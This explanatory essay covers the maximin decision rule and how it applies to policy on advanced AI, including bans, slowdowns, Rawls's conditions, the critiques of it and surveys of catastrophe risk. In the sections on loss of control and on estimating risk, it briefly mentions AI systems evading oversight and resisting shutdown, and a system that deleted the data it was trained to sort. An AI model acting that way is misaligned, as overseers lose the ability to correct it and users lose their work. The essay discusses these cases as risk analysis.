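# Maximin, the worst-off generation and the risk of AI catastrophe

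## The rule, the choice about AI and a worked example

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. It selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The mathematician John von Neumann devised it for games against an intelligent opponent, and in 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to games against nature, in which nobody is trying to make the chooser lose. Philosophers know the word mainly through the political philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) argued for giving priority to the worst-off members of society.

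The rule now appears in arguments about advanced AI, here meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that lawmakers should choose the AI policy with the best worst case, because catastrophe is a serious possibility and nobody can estimate its probability precisely. The reasoning extends to later generations, who have no say in the choice, if they are also at risk.

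### Maximin, leximin and expected value

Write u(a, s) for how good things are if the chooser takes option a and the world turns out to be in state s. A state is a fact that affects the result and that the chooser does not control. To apply maximin, find the lowest value of u(a, s) for each option across all the states, then take the option for which that lowest value is highest:

maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)

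Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If two options have equally bad worst outcomes, leximin ranks them by their second-worst outcomes, then by their third-worst if those also tie, and so on.

The standard rival is expected value, the average of an option's outcomes with each one weighted by its probability, P(s):

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Maximin needs much less information. It requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, with no probabilities and no measure of how much better one outcome is than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example of how leaving these out can lead to a bad choice. One option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second; the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6, and the other's is 5. But if the first scenario has a 99 percent chance, the expected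 values are 6.99 and 14.9, and the maximin choice looks absurd.

But expected value needs probabilities, and the case for maximin begins with the doubt that anyone has them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can name the possible outcomes and say how likely each one is, as a casino can with roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities. John Maynard Keynes's examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Many real cases lie in between. A forecaster may be sure that a probability is between 5 and 30 percent but have no view about where in that range it falls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "ignorance" for cases where people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Maximin is then of little use, because people cannot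 identify the worst outcome from an incomplete list.

### Two rules with one name

Economists and philosophers also use "maximin" for a principle of distributive justice. As the philosopher Jacob Barrett defines this principle, one outcome is more just than another if its worst-off individual is better off. The principle does not involve uncertainty. The best-known related principle is Rawls's difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Rawls measured advantage by primary goods such as income, wealth and positions of responsibility. Economists who borrowed the idea were slow to notice that he did not mean utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative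 Economics and Economic Justice*.

People understandably confuse the two, because the mathematics is the same. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, proved results about choice without probabilities by treating each state of the world as a person and each option as a social arrangement. The requirement that the labels on states should not matter then becomes the requirement that people's names should not matter. Similarly, ignoring states in which all the options do equally well becomes ignoring people whom the choice leaves unaffected. With a few more conditions of this kind, including one that only the ranking of outcomes may count, the only rules left are leximin and its mirror image, which compares options by their best outcomes first. A mildly pessimistic assumption then rules out the mirror image.

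The same mathematics can be applied to states of the world and to people, but the reasons for applying it differ. Only one state of the world will be real, so a terrible result in any other state harms nobody, whereas the worst-off person in a society is real whatever happens. Treating states alike reflects ignorance about which one is actual, while treating people alike reflects impartiality between lives that all count.

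In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the equity criterion and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. He later said that the rule for uncertainty cannot justify the difference principle by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of a society that protects basic liberties, guarantees a decent minimum income and beyond that maximises average welfare. The worst position in that society is tolerable, so a cautious chooser would avoid no grave danger by insisting on the difference principle instead.

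An argument about the worst-off generation and AI needs both ideas, and it helps to see where each one enters. Let w(g, a, s) be the welfare of generation g if the chooser takes option a in state s. The distributive principle scores each outcome by its worst-off generation. The rule for uncertainty then scores each option by its worst outcome. Together they give:

maxₐ minₛ min_g w(g, a, s)

Someone can accept one of these minimums without the other, for instance by averaging over states of the world while putting the worst-off generation first.

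### What an AI catastrophe could be

"AI catastrophe" covers at least three outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent loss of human control, in which people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but AI systems run the world's affairs and nobody can correct or replace them. The third is mass death with recovery, in which an AI system, or people using one, causes a war or an epidemic that kills a large share of humanity, and the survivors eventually rebuild.

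Extinction and a loss of control that permanently ruins humanity's prospects are both existential catastrophes, but a disaster that humanity recovers from is not, however many people it kills.

Loss of control is the least familiar of these. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it might occur if AI systems can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts differ widely on how likely that is. People in the AI industry trade figures for "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, but these are personal best guesses, and there is no scientific method for settling the number. The figures are also hard to compare because some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could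 kill us all* (2026) points out.

### The decision table

Suppose that governments can choose between three policies.

Under fast development, companies build advanced AI as quickly as they can, with few legal conditions. Federal policy in the United States is close to this, since legislation has largely stalled and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

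Slow conditional development lets work on AI continue, but more slowly and only while developers meet safety requirements. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a law to slow advanced AI. Safety experts object that the law would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A ban forbids advanced AI altogether. The closest proposal in Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill combines a ban with a pause, because it would only halt other advanced systems until a new federal agency had rules in place. It faced long odds in Congress when Cappelletti (2026)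 reported on it in September in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

In one state of the world, people can keep control of advanced AI if somebody builds it, and in the other they cannot. The table shows welfare for each combination of choice and state, on an invented scale from 0 to 100. In the last column, p is the probability that advanced AI proves uncontrollable.

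| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 − 90p |
| Slow conditional development | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 − 60p |
| Ban | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 − 5p |

The 0 stands for an existential catastrophe. The 20 stands for something like mass death followed by recovery, assuming that a slower pace and safety checks would prevent the worst damage. A ban gives up most of the benefits of AI in either state. It scores slightly lower in the bad state because someone may evade it, which would do more harm if the technology is uncontrollable.

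Maximin picks the ban, since 45 is the highest of the three worst outcomes. Leximin agrees, as there is no tie to break.

Expected value favours fast development when p is below 1/3, because 90 − 90p is then greater than 80 − 60p. It favours slow development when p is between 1/3 and 6/11, or about 55 percent, and the ban when p is higher, because 50 − 5p is then greater than 80 − 60p. At a 60 percent chance of uncontrollable AI, expected value and maximin both favour the ban. At 10 percent, the expected values are 81 for fast development, 74 for slow development and 49.5 for the ban, so a chooser who follows maximin gives up 31.5 points of expected welfare.

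A chooser does not always need an exact probability. A forecaster who is sure that p lies between 5 and 30 percent can use expected value to choose fast development, which does best throughout that range. Maximin is most useful to someone who has no idea where p lies between 0 and 1, because expected value gives that person no answer.

Maximin does not depend on p, the probability of the bad state. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small, a remark Stanton quotes. Making the risk very small is almost all that matters under expected value, but under maximin the ban still wins even if p falls from one half to one in a million, as long as the bad state stays in the table.

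Maximin's recommendation also depends on which options are listed. Tokson uses maximin to support meaningful regulation, and names as a small first step a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. Maximin favours slow development over fast, but if a ban is added to the list, with the scores above, it favours the ban over both. Anyone who uses the rule to argue for moderate measures therefore needs to explain why a ban is unavailable, or why its worst outcome is worse than it looks.

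That second reply is not far-fetched. If a ban could fail badly, say by driving development into secret military projects, its worst outcome might fall from 45 to 20. The ban would then tie with slow development under maximin, and slow development would win under leximin because 80 is higher than 50. If the ban's worst outcome fell to 19, slow development would win under maximin too.

All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Small changes to them can matter a great deal, for expected value as much as for maximin. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than anything else in the table could replace the 0 with −1,000. Expected value would then no longer favour fast development once p rose above roughly 1 percent, instead of 33 percent. So a person can favour restraint on ordinary expected-value grounds without accepting maximin. The table also assumes that policy does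 not affect whether advanced AI is controllable. If slower work gave researchers time to find a method of control, slow development should score higher than it does here.

### The argument for restraint

"Restraint" here means any policy that slows, pauses, bans or places conditions on advanced AI. The argument for it requires a credible catastrophe, because someone can imagine a disastrous outcome for almost any policy. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes a sliding test: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

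That standard is low, and AI may well meet it. But anyone who says it does is claiming that the chance of catastrophe is not negligible. That is a claim about probability, so the uncertainty in the argument can't be total, though it can be deep.

With that in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Under certain conditions (roughly Rawls's: no reliable probabilities, an intolerable worst case, and little to gain above a secure minimum) it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is best.
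2. The choice about advanced AI meets those conditions, and catastrophe is one of its credible outcomes.
3. Justice between generations gives priority to the generation that fares worst.
4. If fast development ends in catastrophe, some generation fares worse than any generation would under restraint.
5. Governments and developers can put into practice a form of restraint that really does improve the worst outcome.
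6. The reasoning that condemns fast development does not equally condemn restraint, or every other risky advance.
7. What delay costs people alive now is not bad enough to make restraint unacceptable.
8. No less extreme rule suits the situation better and favours fast development.
9. Therefore governments should restrain the development of advanced AI, in whichever workable form has the best worst outcome.

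Every version of the argument needs steps 1 and 2, but someone who rejects priority for the worst-off generation can drop steps 3 and 4 and let u stand for total or average welfare. The remaining argument for restraint depends only on the rule for uncertain outcomes.

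## When it is reasonable to choose by the worst case

The argument for restraint assumes that maximin is sometimes reasonable, though usually it isn't. Rawls (1999), the rule's most famous user, called it an "unusual rule" and "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" in *A Theory of Justice*. He thought it made sense only in situations with certain special features.

### Rawls's three conditions

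Rawls took the features from the economist William Fellner. There are three:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities. Rawls thought that working out an expected gain was the natural way to choose, so the chooser needs some reason to distrust the estimates that go into it.
2. The chooser has little to gain, and "cares very little, if anything", for what lies above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
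3. The rejected options have intolerable outcomes, ones that a person "can hardly accept".

Distrust of the estimates counts for more if the decision is a fundamental one that the chooser must justify to other people.

Rawls illustrated the rule with a choice among three decisions. The results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances the chooser does not control.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
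|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin picks the third decision, which cannot bring in less than $500. Whether that is sensible depends on facts that are not in the table. If the chooser knows that circumstance 3 has a 90 percent chance and the others 5 percent each, the second decision has an expected gain of $1,255 and the third only $775. If the chooser needs $1,400 for an operation, a guaranteed $500 is not enough. Losing $800 would be no disaster for a rich chooser. The case for maximin weakens if any one of the conditions is missing. Rawls said that they work best together, and that the model case for the rule has all three to the highest degree.

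Rawls discussed a series of choices that shows why maximin needs the little-to-gain condition. One option gives either 0 or n, and the other gives either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, the chooser compares "0 or 2" with "0.5 or 1", and a cautious person might well take the second. When n is a million, the chooser compares "0 or a million" with "a millionth or 1". Maximin still requires the second, because a millionth is more than nothing. Rawls accepted that following the rule becomes irrational at some point in the series. It does so because nobody would be content with a guaranteed millionth, not because the chooser ignored probabilities, since the example contains none.

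Rawls applied the conditions to an imaginary case, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. These people have no idea of the probabilities and cannot even list the societies they might end up in. Rawls's principles would guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, while other principles might permit serfdom. Rawls designed the original position to have these features, but a government choosing a real policy has to find out whether the conditions hold.

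### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

A precautionary principle is any rule under which a serious enough threat justifies protective action before anyone has proved the harm. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's three conditions to environmental policy. His "core precautionary principle" calls for precautions against the worst case when those conditions hold. He argued that running the risk then looks like the extreme choice, although people often call precautionary principles extreme.

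In his example, a person chooses between option A, which leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin picks B because its worst outcome is better than being shot. Most people would also pick B if they had no idea of the chances and could live without the extra $50. They might pick A if they learned that it carried only a one in ten million chance of being shot.

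Gardiner added to Rawls's list the requirement that the threats be realistic. Without it, the chooser would also have to consider the chance of being run over on the way to spend the $50 from option B. Both options would then have death as their worst outcome, so maximin would give no reason to prefer B.

This requirement calls for a rough judgement about likelihood, as Price's sliding test does, but not a precise estimate. A hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom can know that it might well be poisonous without knowing whether the chance is 2 percent or 40 percent. The hiker also has little to gain from eating it and much to lose, so this is a strong everyday case for maximin.

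Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good cases too. In his view, the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable. He also claimed that his principle matches people's intuitions about when to take precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this with examples from navigation, where people take many kinds of precaution that do not fit on one scale from weak to strong. That is a fair objection to calling the principle the core of all precaution, but not to the narrower claim that it gives good advice where its conditions hold.

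### Harsanyi's critique

The economist John Harsanyi thought Rawls had picked the wrong rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he recalled that maximin and related rules had been the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until theorists noticed how often they led to unacceptable decisions.

One of his examples is a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so the New Yorker would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. Because dying is worse than having a bad job, someone following maximin must take the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi added, nobody could ever cross a street. He argued that maximin goes wrong by violating a requirement of continuity. As the probability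 of a disaster shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it never does.

Rawls has an easy answer to this example, because two of the three conditions for using maximin are not met. Airlines' safety records give a good estimate of the risk, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. The example refutes maximin as a general rule, but Rawls had never defended it as one.

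Harsanyi granted that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but argued that it is so only where it leads to much the same choice as maximizing expected utility. Expected utility is expected value with each outcome scored by how much the chooser values it. Rawls's table fits Harsanyi's claim. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision has an expected gain of about $633, against $433 for each of the others.

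Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose a voter is offered a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if candidate X wins the election and one that pays $100 if X loses. A voter who bets on X winning is in effect treating X's chance as at least one half. Harsanyi argued that people who follow maximin likewise act as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one, whether or not they think in those terms.

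Harsanyi's charge goes too far as an account of a single choice. Suppose we give Gardiner's example invented values of 100 for the $100, −1 for the slap and −1,000,000 for getting shot. Even if option B is certain to end in a slap, expected value favours it once the chance of getting shot under A exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Someone who picks B may therefore only be acting as if that chance were above 1 in 10,000, which is far below one. The charge holds against people who would follow maximin whatever the stakes, but Rawls's conditions confine the rule to choices with very lopsided stakes, where even a small probability of disaster would justify caution.

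Harsanyi aimed other examples at the difference principle, which gives priority to the worst-off people. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and their doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months of life from the drug. Absolute priority for the worse-off patient means treating the one with cancer, but Harsanyi thought the drug should go to the other patient, who would benefit much more. Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for decisions like this one. Still, his three conditions don't resolve the problem, because the example involves no uncertainty. Anyone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off generation has to answer such cases, even if maximin is the right rule for uncertain outcomes.

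### Whether maximin requires infinite risk aversion

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave objected that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, meaning that they will give up some expected gain to avoid bad outcomes. But someone with finite risk aversion will accept a slightly worse worst case in exchange for a good enough chance of a large enough gain, a trade that maximin always rules out.

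A small calculation shows where the word "infinite" comes from. Suppose a person values x dollars at −1/xᵏ, where a larger k means more risk aversion, and can have either $2 for certain or a gamble that usually pays $100 but might pay only $1. If the chance of getting $1 is 10 percent, the person takes the gamble when k is 3 and the certain $2 when k is 4. If the chance is one in a million, the person takes the gamble until k reaches 20. For any finite k, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of getting $1 is small enough. Maximin picks the certain $2 however small that chance is, which no finite k can match.

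The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this objection. A critic can't work out how risk-averse someone is without knowing the probabilities, and the case for maximin concerns people who have none. The person who turns down the gamble looks absurdly timid only because the chance of getting $1 is one in a million. Without that probability, nobody can say how much expected gain the person gave up.

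Some economists, including Milton Friedman, would answer that there are always probabilities, because people's choices reveal them. Harsanyi makes the same point with his election bets. Sunstein agrees that choices reveal something but doubts that it is worth much. His two dogs make decisions about cars and strangers, and an observer could calculate probabilities from what they do, but the dogs may still have no idea of the real risks. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly argued that a political scientist, if pressed, could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the figure.

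Sunstein's reply answers the charge as Arrow and Musgrave made it. But it doesn't show that pessimism is the right response to having no probabilities, since an optimist who looked only at the best outcomes wouldn't need them either. Rawls's series of choices, with its guaranteed millionth, also shows that refusing every trade can be unreasonable even without probabilities.

Sunstein's reply is also weaker when people know something about the probabilities. Suppose experts agree that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, but have no view about where in that range it lies. A government that followed maximin would give up almost any benefit to remove the danger, though the chance is at most 1 in 2,000. Arrow and Musgrave can restate their objection using the highest figure in the range, and Sunstein accepts that a version of it could work in such cases. But if the range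 runs from 1 to 99 percent, his reply is nearly as strong as under complete uncertainty. So a defender of maximin needs a wide range, or at least one that includes high probabilities. Sunstein thinks that regulators rarely face complete uncertainty.

### The charge of triviality

The opposite complaint is that maximin is unnecessary once Rawls's conditions hold. If the little-to-gain condition is taken literally, so that the chooser cares nothing for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the cautious option is certain to provide everything the chooser wants. The risky option can at best equal it, and might end in disaster. The cautious option therefore has the higher expected value if there is any chance of disaster, and choosing it does not require maximin.

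Rawls's wording was "very little, if anything", which leaves some room for gains that matter slightly. Let g be the value of what the risky option adds if it goes well, L the loss below the guaranteed minimum if it goes badly, and p the probability that it goes badly. Expected value favours caution when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)g, which means p > g / (g + L)

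If the disaster is 10,000 times as bad as the gain is good, caution has the higher expected value whenever the probability of disaster is above roughly 0.01 percent. Anyone who considers the threat realistic probably thinks the probability is higher than that. Maximizing expected value then leads to the same choice as maximin, as Harsanyi claimed it does wherever maximin is reasonable.

Maximin is useful when every credible estimate of p is above the threshold, because people who disagree about p by a factor of a hundred can still agree on the precaution without settling that disagreement. But the case for the precaution is then persuasive because of how large L is compared with g, and other rules would reach the same conclusion.

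The conditions also exclude many of the choices people most want help with. Gardiner judged that the costs of stabilising the climate were manageable, but Sunstein thinks it implausible that people care "very little" about them, since aggressive cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Strict rules against genetically modified crops could deprive very poor people of a cheap source of food. Sunstein expects that removing every worst case associated with AI would also mean losing large gains in health and income. If defenders of maximin keep the condition that the gains forgone must hardly matter, few real policies qualify, and for those that do, almost any decision rule would lead to caution. If they drop it, they have to explain why a guaranteed minimum should outweigh gains that people care about a great deal.

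Sunstein suggests a middle course: asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first option. That seems right if the gap between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but wrong if that gap is trivial and the step from 10 to 15 would transform people's lives.

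The chooser can make these comparisons without probabilities, but must judge how much better or worse the outcomes are as well as rank them. Maximin was attractive partly because it avoided such judgements, but anyone who uses Rawls's conditions to decide when the rule applies has already made them.

### Buchak's two foundations

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), by the philosopher Lara Buchak, distinguishes two attitudes that can lead people to concentrate on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion is pessimism about unknown probabilities. People with this attitude who cannot settle on one set of probabilities choose as if an unfavourable set were correct. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. If scientists worked out the exact probability of a disaster, people who were only ambiguity-averse would see no further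 reason to concentrate on the worst case, while risk-avoidant people would remain just as cautious.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, explains both with the example of a trip to the beach. The trip has a utility of 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if warm and 6 if hot. If the probabilities of cold, warm and hot weather are 20, 40 and 40 percent, the trip's expected utility is 4.

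An ambiguity-averse person might have only conflicting forecasts. One forecast puts the chances of cold, warm and hot weather at 10, 30 and 60 percent, which makes the trip worth 4.7. Another puts them at 30, 50 and 20 percent, which makes it worth 3.3. The most ambiguity-averse person values the trip at the lower figure, 3.3, and a less ambiguity-averse person values it somewhere between the two.

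A risk-avoidant person can accept the original probabilities and still mark the trip down. It is certain to be worth at least 2. There is an 80 percent chance of gaining another 1, and a 40 percent chance of gaining a further 3 on top of that. Expected utility adds these up as 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. The risk-avoidant person shrinks the chance of each gain before adding it, for instance by squaring it:

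2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12

Buchak calls the result risk-weighted expected utility. Individuals can decide, within reason, how much to shrink the chances, and someone can have either attitude without the other.

Maximin is an extreme case of both ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. If a person regards every probability from 0 to 1 as possible, an option's lowest expected value is its worst outcome, so extreme ambiguity aversion gives the same answer as maximin. Weithman (2025) points out in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that risk avoidance also gives this answer if a person ignores every gain that isn't certain.

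Maximin chose a ban in the invented table of AI policies, but milder versions can recommend something quite different. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the chance of uncontrollable AI is between 5 and 30 percent. The lowest expected value in that range is 63 for fast development, 62 for slow conditional development and 48.5 for a ban, so even the most ambiguity-averse forecaster would narrowly choose fast development. A risk-avoidant chooser who knows the probability and squares the chance of the better outcome would prefer slow development to fast once the probability of uncontrollable AI passes about 18 percent, whereas maximizing expected value would require 33 percent. For this chooser, a ban becomes the best option at about 33 percent instead of 55. Under both attitudes, unlike maximin, the choice still depends on the probabilities.

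The two attitudes also justify caution for different lengths of time. Caution that comes from ambiguity aversion should fade as evidence accumulates. If researchers establish that the chance of a disaster is 2 percent, a person who was worried only about not knowing the probability can go back to choosing by expected value, while a risk-avoidant person still has reason to be extra cautious.

Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle. In one argument, which Weithman quotes, she imagines discovering that a social arrangement always puts 60 percent of people in the upper class and 20 percent in each of the other two. People in the original position would then know their chances of ending up in each class. If someone still wants to give priority to the lowest class, the reason cannot be that the chances are unknown.

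Weithman answers that Rawls had good reason to keep such facts out of the original position. Rawls wanted principles of justice that hold for people simply as moral persons, and the sizes of the classes depend on a particular society's technology, resources and culture. This may be a good defence of Rawls, but it is little use to a government choosing a policy on climate or technology, because officials have no reason to ignore a reliable probability when one is available.

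Risk avoidance can support strong precautions. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares two invented climate policies by their outcomes for people in the future. The industrious policy has a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth 500. The precautionary policy cuts the chance of the disaster to 1 percent, but its good outcome is worth 0. Expected utility slightly favours the industrious policy, at −25 against −100. A fairly risk-avoidant person in Buchak's example weights the better outcome by its probability raised to the power of 2.5. This weighting favours the precautionary policy, at about −248 against about −764.

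The people who would live through the disaster have not said how risk-avoidant they are. Buchak argues that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. She compares this person to a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. If she is right, a government should be more careful with the lives of future people than many individuals are with their own.

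Even so, Buchak does not think anyone should assume maximin on another person's behalf. She considers it unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance that things go very well. She speculates that the reasonable limit is to care roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she reaches a similar position on distribution, between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, in which the interests of worse-off people count for more but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh them.

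## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

Tokson considers AI "a prime example" of a technology that governments should regulate by maximin. The argument relies on two of Rawls's conditions, that probabilities are unreliable and that the worst case is intolerable. Tokson addresses whether people have much to gain from running the risk only by saying that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it held back outweighed the harms. Critics of maximin think people have too much to gain from AI for the rule to apply, and some also dispute Tokson's claims about probabilities.

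### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Tokson was replying to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that forecasters have only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to use similar past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk of an accident. Human extinction has no similar cases. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build AI that far exceeds human ability, or lose control of it. Another way is to rely on a theory. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones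 are. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, but even a forecaster with a good record may habitually exaggerate the probability of rare events without the record showing it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that a standard scoring method would need something like a hundred million forecasts to reliably rank the first above the second. So someone who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million could still have an excellent record.

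Tokson replies that the estimates are rough but not baseless. Most extinction scenarios break down into steps: people build AI with greater general ability than humans, the AI does not share human goals, and humanity dies out after losing its dominant position. Each step has precedents. Computers beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. An estimator can assign a probability to each step and multiply these to get the probability of the whole scenario.

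Multiplying uncertain probabilities compounds the uncertainty. If we know only that each of the three steps has a probability between 10 and 90 percent, their product could be anywhere between 0.1 and 73 percent. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

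Tokson's two arguments are also in tension. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a usable estimate, policymakers can use expected value and do not need maximin. If it doesn't, Tokson seems to have little basis for calling the risk substantial. The arguments are compatible only if the estimate is good enough to show that the threat is realistic but too imprecise to weigh against the benefits of AI. That position is coherent, and a range from 0.1 to 73 percent fits it fairly well. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight, which may be enough to show that the threat is realistic.

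### What surveys and forecasts say

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. One version of its question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent, with individual answers from 0 to 100. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5 percent on three of the four versions of the question and 10 percent on the other. Tokson's statement that a majority of experts put the risk at 10 percent or more is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to the version with the 10 percent median.

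More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is made up of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel repeatedly, and in May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

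The table compares these figures with three others. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar exercise with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the 2023 question.

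| Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Middle 90% of answers: 0 to 70% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% | Middle half: 0.25 to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Three-quarters at or below 1% |
| "Concerned" experts, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | |
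| "Skeptical" group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | |
| AI experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% | |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 10% | |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Mean 50.5% | |

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. People who go to a public event about AI and existential risk are presumably more worried than most. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a milder version of the same bias among AI researchers, who often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world.

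A reader of their essay pointed out that risk estimates may already assume people will act to prevent the disaster. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of extinction by asteroid near zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. Likewise, a researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent may be assuming that governments will step in. In that case, the figure is not the probability of catastrophe under fast development, which is the number that belongs in a decision table. The 2026 forecasts avoid part of this problem by fixing the speed of progress, though respondents still had to guess how governments would react.

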